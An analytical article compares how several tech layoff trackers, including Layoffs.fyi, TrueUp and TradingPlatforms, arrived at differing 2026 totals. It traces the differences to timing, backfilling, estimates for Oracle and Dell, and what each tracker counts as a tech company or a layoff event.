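# How Layoffs.fyi, TrueUp and other trackers count the tech layoffs of 2026

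## The May 2026 totals and who produced them

No government keeps a worldwide list of layoffs at technology companies. The totals in the news come mostly from trackers, which are sites and firms that keep a running count of job cuts. In May 2026, three totals for the year so far were circulating. Layoffs.fyi, a free public database, counted 111,173 people at 147 companies. TradingPlatforms, a British firm that puts customers in touch with brokers, counted 118,473 at 189 firms. The third total was about 128,000 across 286 "events", and it is unclear who produced it. The counts have climbed since. Layoffs.fyi stood at 123,305 in early September, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). TradingPlatforms had reached 163,427 by 8 August, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026)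 (a lakh is 100,000). Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, gave 196,000 on 23 October.

A layoff event is one entry in a tracker's list, usually one announced round of cuts at one company. Meta cut jobs in January and March and then announced 8,000 more cuts in April, for a total of 10,400, according to African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026). Meta is therefore one company with at least three events, so "147 companies" and "286 events" count different things.

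An announced cut is a job reduction that a company has said it will make, whether or not anyone has left yet. TradingPlatforms added Meta's 8,000 cuts to its total in April, though Meta did not plan to carry them out until 20 May. In its notes on a monthly US job-cut report, CME Group warns that this kind of count does not separate cuts due soon from cuts far off, or layoffs from attrition, where staff numbers fall because a company does not replace people who leave.

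US law requires many employers to give advance notice of a large layoff, known as a WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) notice. Several trackers search state records of these notices for layoffs that the press has missed.

### Who keeps the lists, and what they get from it

Layoffs.fyi is the project of one man, Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco. He began it in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, hoping to draw attention to the layoffs and help people who had lost jobs find new employers. The site now lists more than 4,400 layoff events at more than 2,900 companies. Lee adds a layoff only if he can verify it through a press report, a company announcement or some other source, and he accepts that the result is probably an undercount.

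Lee lets anyone use the data for free if they credit the site, which brings it publicity. Bloomberg, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* have cited it, and Slate ran an article titled "Why One Random Dude Is Better at Tracking Tech Layoffs Than the Government". The site's front page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, promotes a monthly newsletter and Comprehensive.io, which lists salary ranges for 6,000 tech companies.

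CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) describes TrueUp as a job-search platform. It gathers reports of layoffs and estimates a total for each month, according to TechSpot (2026). The tracker probably helps TrueUp attract people who have just lost a tech job or expect to. For 2025, TrueUp counted about 246,000 layoffs, while NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives the Layoffs.fyi count as 122,549.

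TradingPlatforms, which HR Dive (2026) calls a "U.K. broker connection firm", has no obvious business reason to count layoffs, but it appears to gain publicity from doing so. It sends news outlets a finished article with a ranking of companies, quotations from its own analyst and a free dataset on Google Drive, and it asks anyone who uses the data to link back to the source. Such links bring in readers and help a site rise in search results. African Eye Report printed one of these articles with the covering note still in it, including the words "I am sharing our latest report".

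RationalFX works the same way. The Manila Times' *Global tech layoffs top 30,000 in early 2026* (2026) identifies it as a UK-based foreign exchange and international payments company, but Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026*, calls it a "financial research platform". The firm was already counting layoffs in 2025. Greenberg (2025), in *Tech Layoffs Show No Signs of Stopping*, reported its count of 11,299 for the opening weeks of that year, compiled from company announcements and the lists of TrueUp, TechCrunch (a technology news site) and Layoffs.fyi.

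### Are RationalFX and TradingPlatforms connected?

The press releases from RationalFX and TradingPlatforms are very similar. The Nigerian-focused site ITEdgeNews ran one from each firm. In *Tech layoffs* (2026), RationalFX presents its "latest report detailing the depth of global tech industry layoffs in 2026", and in *Cloud and SaaS companies account for 28,000 of April's 80,000+ tech layoffs* (2026), TradingPlatforms introduces its own report in nearly the same words. Both releases give their aim as "to better understand the true scale" of the year's layoffs, and their closing paragraphs on method are almost identical. RationalFX's February release, which ran in African Eye Report's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), and TradingPlatforms' April release both list TrueUp, TechCrunch and state WARN databases as sources.

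The timing is also suggestive. RationalFX had counted 30,700 cuts by mid-February and 45,363 by 11 March; the second figure is from Network World's *Tech layoffs surpass 45,000 in early 2026* (2026). TradingPlatforms' series picks up in April, at about 80,000.

None of this shows that the two firms have a common owner. They put forward different analysts, Alan Cohen for RationalFX and Stanislava Savisheva for TradingPlatforms, and the coverage of their reports mentions no corporate link. A shared publicity agency or plain copying would produce the same pattern. In any case, one firm's numbers don't confirm the other's, since both draw on the same lists.

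### Where 118,473 came from

TradingPlatforms built its total of 118,473 from other trackers' lists. It names TrueUp as its first source, but the total is not TrueUp's own count. CFO Brew, quoting TrueUp directly in mid-May, gave that count as more than 135,700. By late June, according to HR Dive, TradingPlatforms was also drawing on Layoffs.fyi, so its number was partly a blend of the two trackers that people compare it with.

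Little record of the May release remains. GRIP's *Tech layoffs accelerate as AI automation looms* cites a TradingPlatforms count of "over 100,000" from the usual three sources, which may be the same report. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026), written when the total had reached 160,377, refers readers to a research page on TradingPlatforms' site for the method and data. If TradingPlatforms updates that page with each new total, the older totals remain available only where other outlets reprinted them.

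Year-end projections give a rough date for the count of 118,473 cuts. TradingPlatforms often projects its count to the end of the year at the average daily pace so far. In April it counted 93,038 cuts and projected 298,701, which fits a count that ran to 24 April, the 114th day of the year. A projection of about 340,000 circulated in May. If it was based on the 118,473 figure, the same calculation dates that figure to 7 or 8 May.

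If that date is right, TradingPlatforms added 25,435 cuts in two weeks, but TrueUp recorded only about 18,600 in all of April and nearly 16,000 in the first half of May. More likely, the firm was backfilling (adding or correcting past entries) and included layoffs from earlier in the year that it had missed.

Anyone compiling a total also has to choose between conflicting numbers for the same company. TradingPlatforms put Oracle's cuts at 25,254. CFO Brew, reporting TrueUp's data, gave 30,000. SkillSyncer, a smaller tracker whose data appear in Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026), had 30,254. SkillSyncer's figure is exactly 5,000 higher than TradingPlatforms', so a slip or a revised estimate seems more likely than two independent counts. A difference of about 5,000 at this one company is roughly 4% of TradingPlatforms' May total.

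### The figure of 128,000 across 286 events

The best candidate is TrueUp's own count from the first half of May. TrueUp counts layoff events, 520 of them by August according to AlgeriaTech (2026), whereas TradingPlatforms gave the number of firms alongside its May total.

Actually Useful Extensions (2026), the blog of a company that makes browser add-ons, reported an earlier total of 119,721 people laid off in 265 events. It gave an average of 958 people a day, which implies a count covering 125 days, to 5 May. The blog is a weak source and does not name its tracker. But TrueUp's mid-May total was just over 135,700, of which nearly 16,000 fell in May, so TrueUp must have ended April at roughly 119,700 and is probably the blog's source. A count of 128,000 people across 286 events falls between the two totals. It has 21 more events and some 8,300 more people than the 5 May count, and about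 7,700 fewer people than the mid-May count.

TradingPlatforms is the other possible source. HR Tech Feed's *Are AI tech layoffs real?* (2026) reported a later total from the firm, 127,998, which rounds to 128,000. That total was available by early June but came without a count of events, so whoever wrote "286 events" would have needed another source for that count.

A third total of about 128,000 is probably a coincidence. An anonymous dashboard, AI Donkey Chase's *$725 billion for GPUs. 128,000+ jobs cut. Same year* (2026), shows 128,028 US tech cuts and 247 events, and credits the total to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that publishes monthly figures on announced US job cuts. Its event count and timing don't match those of the other two totals. Challenger had counted only 85,411 tech cuts by the end of April, and the dashboard's stated coverage runs through June.

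TrueUp fits better than TradingPlatforms, but the fit is circumstantial, and the origin of the figure remains unsettled.

### The totals in order of date

The Layoffs.fyi total must have passed 111,173 between about 12 and 28 May, though backfilling could shift these bounds by a few days. The Nation Thailand (2026), using Layoffs.fyi data, counted about 81,700 cuts in the first quarter and a further 20,000 in the first six weeks of the second, or roughly 101,700 by 12 May. On 28 May, Business Today (2026) put the month's losses at nearly 30,000. *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (IANS, 2026) gives the tracker's final figure for May as 28,889 and its running total on 6 June as 116,739. Almost all of May's cuts were therefore already on the list by 28 May.

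| Date of the count | Total | Companies or events | Tracker | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April (calculated) | 93,038 | not given | TradingPlatforms | African Eye Report |
| End of April | 100,443 | 155 layoffs at 143 companies | SkillSyncer | Voronoi |
| About 5 May (calculated) | 119,721 | 265 events | Probably TrueUp | Actually Useful Extensions |
| **7 or 8 May, if the 340,000 projection rests on it** | **118,473** | **189 firms** | **TradingPlatforms** | |
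| About 12 May | about 101,700 | not given | Layoffs.fyi | The Nation Thailand |
| **First half of May, if it is TrueUp's** | **about 128,000** | **286 events** | **Unsettled** | |
| Mid-May | over 135,700 | not given | TrueUp | CFO Brew |
| **Between about 12 and 28 May** | **111,173** | **147 companies** | **Layoffs.fyi** | |
| By early June | 127,998 | not given | TradingPlatforms | HR Tech Feed |
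| 6 June | 116,739 | not given | Layoffs.fyi | IANS |

*The three totals from the opening paragraph are in bold.*

Some of the disagreement disappears when the counts are put in date order. TradingPlatforms' 118,473 is well below TrueUp's 135,700, but if the estimated dates are right, TrueUp's count was around 120,000 only two or three days earlier. In that case, TradingPlatforms nearly agreed with its main source that week.

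The gap between Layoffs.fyi and the other trackers remains after correcting for dates. In mid-May, TrueUp's total was about a third higher than a Layoffs.fyi total from within a few days of it. Correcting for dates widens the gap with TradingPlatforms, because the lower Layoffs.fyi number is probably the later one. On 6 June, Layoffs.fyi had still not reached the total that TradingPlatforms had published in May.

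## What counts as a layoff

Even on the same date, TrueUp's total was about a third higher than Layoffs.fyi's. One possible reason is that each tracker has its own rules about which layoffs to include, what number to record and which month to list them under. Meta's spring layoff is a good test of those rules because its dates are on record.

A tracker could reasonably date Meta's 8,000 job cuts to April, May or July 2026. Meta announced the cuts, about 10% of its staff, in a memo on 23 April. It would also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Chief people officer Janelle Gale, who wrote the memo, said Meta was announcing the cuts early because details had already leaked, Fortune (2026) reported. The layoffs began as planned on 20 May, according to Ruwitch's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). WARN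 notices for Meta's California offices followed two days later. The largest listed in LayoffCheck's *Meta Layoffs* covers 2,212 jobs in Menlo Park and takes effect on 22 July.

Of the trackers, Roger Lee's Layoffs.fyi has the strictest written rule. Every entry needs a link to a source, Lee leaves out rumours, and the site states that "accuracy takes priority over completeness". A leaked plan can still be listed once the press reports it. LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026) published a table of the year's largest cuts on 2 May, which lists Meta's 8,000 cuts under 17 April, six days before the memo. The Indian news site did not name its source, but the table's total of 92,272 and its Oracle figure together fit Layoffs.fyi and none of the other trackers.

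Lee seems to have moved Meta's cuts from April to a later date. If the first quarter's total was about 81,700, the earlier total of 92,272 included some 10,600 cuts in April. By 6 June, Layoffs.fyi's total was 116,739, with nearly 28,900 of those cuts in May, which leaves only about 6,100 for April and the first days of June combined. April's count must have fallen, and Meta's is the only April entry in the table big enough to explain the drop.

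TrueUp counted the Meta cuts in April. CFO Brew says TrueUp's total covers people "either laid off or part of announced cuts", and Gonzales warns readers not to treat it as a count of completed layoffs. TrueUp's monthly totals are estimates, presumably because some companies give only a percentage or no number.

SkillSyncer takes its entries from company announcements, SEC filings, established news outlets and LinkedIn. It leaves out layoffs that a company announces only as a percentage of its staff. The monthly figures that Voronoi reproduces for January to March add up to 98,623, out of a four-month total of 100,443. That leaves 1,820 for April, which can't include Meta's 8,000. Either SkillSyncer was waiting until May to count them, or it treated Meta's 10% cut as a percentage-only announcement.

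TradingPlatforms first counted the 8,000 in April, then placed them in May in its report on the first half of the year, which Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026) summarises. LayoffTracker.us, which works from WARN notices, dates a layoff by the day it takes effect and uses the announcement date only if that day is missing. Under that rule, the Menlo Park jobs belong to July.

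The choice of month does not affect a full-year total if the announcement and the departures fall in the same year, but it matters a great deal for a total taken in mid-May.

### Oracle: 25,254 or 30,000?

Oracle, the database and cloud company, has the largest entry on all four lists. When it made the cuts, it did not confirm how many people it was laying off.

The figure of 30,000 started as a forecast. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated in a research note that Oracle might cut between 20,000 and 30,000 jobs to free up cash for data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Could Axe 30,000 Jobs as AI Data Centre Costs Surge* (2026). NDTV's archive page *Oracle Layoffs 2026* (2026) shows a headline with that range from 2 February. On 31 March, Oracle emailed workers in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries, telling them it was their last working day. The Next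 Web (2026) reported the emails and repeated the bank's range because there was no official number.

Other reporters were careful at first. The technology site The Register called the 30,000 "rumored", and Business Insider's reporters wrote that they could not immediately learn the full extent of the cuts. Pixel Envy's blog post *Oracle Laid Off (Tens of?) Thousands of People in March* quotes both. But by 23 April, NerdWallet was stating as fact that Oracle had laid off 30,000 workers. TrueUp and LatestLY's table used the same number. The trackers took the top of a range that a bank had published two months before the layoffs.

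The other figure, 25,254, looks far more exact. The earliest list to include it seems to be RationalFX's for the first quarter, in ITEdgeNews' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026). TradingPlatforms gave the same number in April but called it "an estimated 25,254", although estimates are usually rounded.

The last three digits probably come from an older layoff. In September 2025, Oracle filed WARN notices for 254 jobs (187 in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara), all due to end on 3 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle cuts over 200 jobs in California as earnings release nears*. On 21 January 2026, Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* presented what looks like the same layoff as new, with the same cities and numbers, citing an "Open Tools report" for the filings. Anyone collecting 2026 layoffs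 from the press would have found 254 Oracle jobs in January and a much larger cut in March.

RationalFX's number is 25,000 plus 254, and SkillSyncer's 30,254 is 30,000 plus the same 254. This would explain why the two differ by exactly 5,000, and both probably include a layoff from the year before. The 25,000 could be the midpoint of TD Cowen's range. Whatever its source, it was in circulation by the end of March. InterviewPal's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026), a page on a commercial site for job seekers, has one entry with 25,000 cuts and another with 30,000.

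Oracle's annual report, published in late June, gave the first official figures. The company had 141,000 employees on 31 May 2026, down from about 162,000 a year earlier. It spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, up from $374 million the year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) treated the difference of 21,000 as the number of people who had lost their jobs. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) more accurately called it a net reduction, which can differ from the number of layoffs because hiring lowers it and resignations raise it.

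The net figure also covers more than the March round. Eurofound, the European Union agency that records large restructurings, lists an earlier Oracle plan to cut more than 3,000 jobs worldwide between November 2025 and January 2026. If Oracle laid off those 3,000 people and then 30,000 more in the spring, it would have needed to hire 12,000 more people than it lost through resignations and retirements to finish the year only 21,000 smaller. With 25,000 spring layoffs, it would have needed to hire 7,000 more. Oracle was also expanding its data centres, so either is possible, but both seem like a lot of hiring in a year of deep cuts.

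Some of the people Oracle laid off in March may still have been on the payroll on 31 May. *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that the company's notice in Washington state covered 491 jobs and took effect on 1 June. People Matters (2026) gives the same date for roughly 700 jobs in California. Notice periods in other countries may be longer. The true number of layoffs is therefore probably below 30,000, but the annual report doesn't show how far below.

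The trackers were slow to correct their entries. TradingPlatforms still listed 25,254 layoffs at Oracle in its 26 June analysis, which HR Dive covered. TradingPlatforms raised the figure to 25,754 after a round of about 600 cuts in Romania. TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* gives Layoffs.fyi's total at the time of the filing as more than 119,800, some 3,000 higher than on 6 June, so Lee had probably not yet lowered the Oracle entry by 9,000.

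Sources also differ on the month of Oracle's layoff, which happened on 31 March but which NerdWallet dates to 6 April. Telecom Live's *Tech Layoffs cross 92,000 in April* (2026) calls April the worst month for announced tech cuts in at least two years, with 45,800 people affected, while TrueUp counted about 18,600 that month. The article does not include a method for its figure, but counting Oracle's layoff in April would account for most of the difference.

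### Dell and the 11,000 layoffs that appeared later

The computer maker Dell reported in its annual report in March that its workforce had fallen from about 108,000 to about 97,000 in the year to 31 January 2026, but it did not announce a round of 11,000 layoffs. Severance costs were $569 million, down from $693 million the year before, according to the Reuters story *Dell workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2026, filing shows*.

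Dell attributed its savings to reorganisations, limits on outside hiring and "other actions". Tech Newsday's *Dell cuts 11,000 jobs as workforce shrinks for third consecutive year* (2026) notes that the company did not present the fall in its workforce as a single large layoff. Business Insider's *The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026) says that the fall includes both layoffs and attrition. All but one month of Dell's financial year was in 2025, so most of the departures probably happened before 2026.

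LatestLY's table nevertheless lists a cut of 11,000 at Dell, dated 14 March 2026, as the third-largest of the year. This seems inconsistent with the treatment of Oracle. If Lee counted the fall in Dell's headcount as a layoff, the same method would give Oracle 21,000.

Dell is missing from the top-ten lists of both RationalFX and TradingPlatforms, where 11,000 cuts would have put it third. A firm rule against counting attrition is unlikely to be the reason. RationalFX's 2025 list included 5,000 cuts at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, a figure that covered attrition and three years of reductions, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025).

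TrueUp and SkillSyncer probably counted Dell in their March totals. Without Oracle, each has about 20,000 cuts that month. Layoffs.fyi had over 46,000 for March, according to SightsIn Plus' *Tech Layoffs Cross 1 Lakh in 2026 as May Job Cuts Surge* (2026), which leaves a little over 16,000 without Oracle and only about 5,000 without Oracle and Dell. If TrueUp and SkillSyncer left Dell out, they must have found around four times as many March layoffs at the remaining companies as Layoffs.fyi did. That is possible, since both list more companies than Layoffs.fyi, but the simpler explanation is that they counted Dell.

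The Dell entry also shows how backfilling can raise a total. In April, TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) gave Layoffs.fyi's count for the first quarter as 70,474. By May, the count for that quarter had risen by about 11,200, to about 81,700, according to The Nation Thailand.

A late entry for Dell's 11,000 cuts accounts for all but about 200 of the increase. Layoffs.fyi stood at just over 38,000 when Dell's annual report came out in mid-March, and Oracle's 30,000 would have taken it to about 68,000 by the end of the month. That leaves roughly 2,500 of the 70,474 for every other layoff in the second half of March, too few to include Dell. Dell was in LatestLY's table with a March date by 2 May, so Lee must have added it after the end of March.

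Anyone who compares two of the tracker's totals can easily mistake such an entry for new layoffs. The total rose from 70,474 in April to about 101,700 on 12 May, which a reader could take to mean that tech companies had cut 31,000 jobs in six weeks. Layoffs.fyi's own count for those weeks was about 20,000.

### PayPal and the problem of percentages

PayPal plans to cut about 20% of its workforce, possibly 4,760 people, over two to three years. TrueUp's chart showed a large block of PayPal layoffs in May, but TechSpot pointed out that it was unclear how many of the cuts, if any, would happen that month. A total for May 2026 may therefore include people who won't leave PayPal until 2028.

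Layoffs.fyi probably counted PayPal in May as well. Its figures imply roughly 9,400 layoffs in the first 12 days of the month. The security company Cloudflare accounts for about 1,100 of these. The software firm Freshworks, which was cutting 11% of its roughly 4,500 staff, accounts for about 500. PayPal's 4,760 would account for much of the rest.

The figure of 4,760 was calculated as 20% of 23,800. Many companies announce cuts as percentages, so a tracker must either leave the layoff out or work out a number. SkillSyncer leaves it out, which avoids guesswork but can miss large cuts.

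Firms that put a number on such cuts can make them look more certain than they are. Pinterest told investors in January that its layoffs would affect "less than 15%" of its workforce, which is only an upper limit. RationalFX and TradingPlatforms both list 677 layoffs at Pinterest. ITEdgeNews' *Amazon accounts for over half of 2026's global tech layoffs* (2026) gives 677 in the RationalFX ranking and 675 in a later paragraph. The difference hardly affects the total, but it suggests that at least one of the numbers was calculated.

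### Microsoft's buyouts

In a buyout, a company offers money to employees who agree to leave. Nobody is dismissed, and the company does not know how many people will leave until they answer. Microsoft offered buyouts in April, and Fortune reported them alongside Meta's layoffs.

The buyouts don't appear among the largest cuts in LatestLY's table or in TradingPlatforms' top ten for late April. SkillSyncer counted only 1,820 cuts that month, so it probably excluded them too. Tech trackers usually seem to leave buyouts out, which is defensible because people who take them have chosen to go. But a company can then shrink by thousands without adding to these totals, while at least one of them included Dell's resignations and retirements.

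Lists that cover companies outside the tech industry can count layoffs more loosely. Business Insider's layoffs list includes 30,000 job cuts at the delivery company UPS, although UPS said it would make them through attrition and expected to offer its drivers a voluntary programme.

TradingPlatforms later added Microsoft to its list, with about 5,500 layoffs in sales, consulting and the Xbox games business. Microsoft had not confirmed an exact number.

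| Case | Layoffs.fyi | TrueUp | SkillSyncer | TradingPlatforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's spring layoffs | 30,000, March | 30,000, March | 30,254, March | 25,254, later 25,754 |
| Dell's smaller workforce | 11,000, March | Probably counted, March | Probably counted, March | Not in top ten |
| Meta's 8,000 cuts | April, then probably May | April | Not counted by end of April | April, then May |
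| PayPal's plan | Probably counted, May | Counted, May | Figures end in April | Not given |
| Microsoft's buyouts | Not among the largest entries | Not given | Probably not counted | Not in top ten |

*The Layoffs.fyi entries for Oracle and Dell, and the April date for Meta, rest on LatestLY's table, which does not name its source.*

### What strict and loose rules get wrong

A strict rule misses layoffs that nobody reports. In March, before Oracle's cuts, TrueUp had counted more than 55,000 layoffs at 168 companies, according to IBTimes UK, while Layoffs.fyi had counted 38,000 at 60. To help fill the gaps, Lee asks visitors to Layoffs.fyi to tell him about missing layoffs. When a layoff is known but its size isn't, a tracker can add it to a total only by making an estimate. The travel site Expedia and the phone company T-Mobile, for example, both cut staff early in the year without saying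 how many.

A tracker with a loose rule can count the same job twice. The risk is greatest when it combines press reports with WARN notices, because a company's global announcement already includes its American workers. LayoffCheck, for example, lists Meta's 8,000 layoffs and has separate entries for the 2,212 jobs in Menlo Park and 313 in Sunnyvale. LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* page mixes the two kinds of entry in the same way. This is harmless for browsing, but anyone who adds up the entries will get too high a total. RationalFX and TradingPlatforms run the same risk, and their press releases do not explain how they remove duplicates.

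Layoffs spread over several years cause a similar problem. If PayPal lays off 1,500 people in 2027, a tracker that has already counted all 4,760 must leave them out. It is also easy to attribute cuts to the wrong year. Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. RationalFX kept the two rounds separate, but The Nation Thailand gave the combined figure of 30,000 in an article about the layoffs of 2026.

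Layoffs.fyi is stricter about whether a layoff happened than about how many people it affected. A press report is enough to support an entry, and that report may repeat a bank's estimate rather than a company's announcement. If LatestLY's table reflects the tracker, Oracle and Dell made up 41,000 of the 111,173 layoffs that Layoffs.fyi listed in May, or about 37%. Oracle's figure is the top of a forecast, and Dell's is a fall in headcount that mostly took place in 2025. Using Oracle's net reduction of 21,000 and leaving Dell out would lower the total to about 91,000.

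Oracle and Dell also make the trackers look closer together than they are. In May, TradingPlatforms' total was only 7,300 higher than Layoffs.fyi's, but TradingPlatforms counted fewer layoffs at Oracle and, judging by its top ten, none at Dell. Without those two companies, TradingPlatforms had about 93,200 layoffs and Layoffs.fyi had about 70,200. That gap of around 23,000 is about three times the gap between the totals.

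## What counts as a tech company

Part of the remaining gap of about 23,000 between TradingPlatforms and Layoffs.fyi may come from what each one treats as a tech company.

A "tech layoff" can mean any job cut at a tech company, a cut of technical staff at any company, or only a cut that meets both conditions. Laying off a warehouse worker at Amazon fits the first meaning. CFO Brew reported that General Motors cut hundreds of IT jobs in May, which fits the second meaning because GM is a carmaker. Laying off a programmer at Meta fits all three.

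TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi and TradingPlatforms all use the first meaning. Gonzales warns that TrueUp's total is not limited to technical jobs. TradingPlatforms' figure of 16,600 for Amazon includes about 600 cuts that affected both logistics staff and the robotics unit, according to a press release in Oman Observer's *Tech layoffs at 93,000 in 4 months of 2026* (2026). Layoffs.fyi labels the total on its front page "tech employees laid off", which suggests the third meaning, but its Dell entry covers the company's whole workforce. In its report on the tracker's May figures, IANS also names Uber, which cut jobs in a division that handles human resources and recruiting.

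These totals therefore don't show how many programmers and engineers lost their jobs. They include Amazon's logistics staff and leave out IT staff at banks and hospitals. *The 10 Biggest Tech Company Layoffs Of 2025*, from the trade magazine CRN, states that it also excludes cuts to internal IT teams at companies such as the electric-car maker Rivian and the food-delivery firm Just Eat.

### Where the trackers draw the line

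Roger Lee told Slate in January 2023 that he has no strict definition of a tech company. The methods page of Layoffs.fyi explains how he verifies a layoff, but not how he decides whether a company belongs on the list.

Lee seems to have widened the list over the years. In July 2022, Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022) described the site as tracking startups and tech companies that had recently gone public. Its largest entries in 2026 are Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta, according to Free Press Journal, and none of them fits that description. The list may have grown because the layoffs spread. Lee says startups made most of the cuts in early 2022 and bigger companies followed late that year, NerdWallet reports. Either way, comparing 2026 with the tracker's first two years partly means comparing different lists of companies.

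The 2026 list also includes Lucid Motors, which makes electric cars, and Zomato, an Indian food-delivery app. CRN gives companies in these two businesses as examples of what it leaves out.

TradingPlatforms' press releases don't define tech either, but they sort companies into sectors. The April release, in ITEdgeNews (2026), includes e-commerce, telecommunications, logistics, healthcare technology and electric vehicles alongside more obvious tech sectors.

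The sector names are a poor guide to how broad the list is. The only company under "Logistics", with 2,000 layoffs, is probably WiseTech Global, which makes software for logistics firms. *Tech Employee Layoffs 2026* (Index.dev, 2026), a guide from a hiring platform, reports that WiseTech cut 2,000 jobs in February. The payments company Block accounts for about 4,000 of the 4,499 layoffs under "Blockchain & Crypto". The August release, also in ITEdgeNews (2026), lists Cisco, best known for network equipment, under enterprise software.

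The April release gives 4,213 layoffs for the whole hardware sector, so Dell's 11,000 cannot have been in the total.

CFO Brew and TechSpot both describe TrueUp's count as covering "tech companies", and neither gives a definition from the tracker.

Some analysts avoid the problem by using an official category. The careers site Careeronaut prefers the US government's Information sector and calls Layoffs.fyi's idea of tech "broader". The official sector is narrower in some ways, since it excludes computer makers, but it covers publishing, broadcasting and film as well as software, telecommunications and data processing. Using it as a stand-in for tech means counting the phone company Verizon and leaving out Dell, while Layoffs.fyi appears to do the opposite.

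### Companies, firms and events

Suppose a company lays off 100 people in January, 50 in February and 200 in April. A tracker that counts companies will show one company that laid off 350 people, while a tracker that counts events will show three layoffs averaging about 117 people each. Layoffs will therefore look much smaller in the second tracker, even though both show the same total.

Only the May total with 286 entries counts layoff events. To convert that total into a number of companies, one needs to know how often companies cut jobs more than once.

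Voronoi reports that SkillSyncer counted 155 layoff events at 143 companies in the first four months of 2026, or about 1.1 per company. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026) lists 143 events at 119 companies over about a year and a half, or 1.2 per company. It is an incomplete, machine-made extract from Layoffs.fyi's pages, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It shows eBay, TikTok, Atlassian and the games company Rec Room each cutting jobs at least three times. The ratio is higher, about 1.5, over the six years of Layoffs.fyi's full database, because companies have more time to make repeat cuts.

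At an average of 1.1 to 1.2 events per company, 286 events would represent roughly 240 to 265 companies, still far more than the 147 on Layoffs.fyi's list but less than twice as many.

News reports also confuse companies with events. The "168 companies" that IBTimes UK attributed to TrueUp in March were probably events. Index.dev gives 132 events, apparently from TrueUp, for a date that works out to the end of February, and the count had reached 265 by about 5 May. A count of 168 events in mid-March fits between those two figures.

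Layoffs.fyi counts companies on its front page but layoff events in Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*. Dividing the tracker's count by the front page's count would not give the share of companies that blamed AI.

The company count can also change with little effect on the number of people. For 2025, Layoffs.fyi's count rose from 257 companies in NerdWallet's article to 278 in Free Press Journal's, while the number of people rose by only 57. For 2026, it rose from 147 companies in May to 289 in early September, although TradingPlatforms called June and July unusually quiet. This may be partly because 46 of the 143 events in Keenable's extract have no headcount. When Lee adds a company without one, the company count can rise while the total number of people stays the same.

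### Why TrueUp's total for 2025 was twice as high

The 2025 totals are easier to compare because the year is over, so a few days' difference in timing no longer matters. Index.dev gives 245,953 people laid off in 783 events. It does not name its tracker, but the number matches the roughly 246,000 that CFO Brew attributes to TrueUp. The Business Standard's *Global tech companies with the highest layoffs* (2026) gives 124,201 people at 271 companies, without naming a tracker. This is almost certainly the Layoffs.fyi count, which Careeronaut puts at 124,281. TrueUp's total is about 122,000 higher than Layoffs.fyi's.

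CFO Brew does not break down TrueUp's total by company. The best substitute is RationalFX's list for 2025, which used TrueUp as a source and reached a similar total of 244,851, according to ITEdgeNews (2026). Business Today (2025) lists three large RationalFX entries that Layoffs.fyi probably left out: 12,000 layoffs at the Indian IT-services company TCS, 11,000 at the consulting and IT-services firm Accenture, and 10,000 at the Japanese electronics maker Panasonic.

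The evidence that Layoffs.fyi left out TCS, Accenture and Panasonic is indirect. Index.dev reproduces a ranking of the ten largest tech layoffs between March 2020 and late October 2025. The smallest is a cut of 9,000 at Amazon, so all three companies should appear, but none does. The ranking probably comes from Layoffs.fyi by way of Statista, a data publisher. Just after giving Layoffs.fyi's totals, NerdWallet names six companies that announced layoffs of more than 10,000 (Amazon, Intel, Tesla, Google, Meta and Microsoft), and the same six appear in the ranking. Lee could still have listed Accenture's cuts as several events, each too small for the ranking.

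Verizon is probably missing from Layoffs.fyi too. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company planned to cut about 15,000 jobs, and according to Index.dev it began laying off more than 13,000 people on 20 November. Layoffs.fyi's total was 112,732 earlier that autumn, according to Telecom Live's *Over 1,00,000 job cuts rattle tech industry in 2025* (2025). The highest figure for the full year, 124,281, is only about 11,500 above that, which is too small an increase to include Verizon's layoffs unless Lee reduced another large entry in the meantime.

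It is less clear whether TrueUp counted Verizon's cuts. RationalFX's ranking came out before the cuts, and the firm's year-end release does not mention them. Index.dev puts Verizon among the largest tech layoffs of 2025, but its figures for the other companies don't match RationalFX's, so they may come from a different tracker. The technology news site TechCrunch may not have counted the cuts either. A copy of its list on All Global News (2025) has only 4,505 layoffs for November, though the copy could date from before Verizon's cuts.

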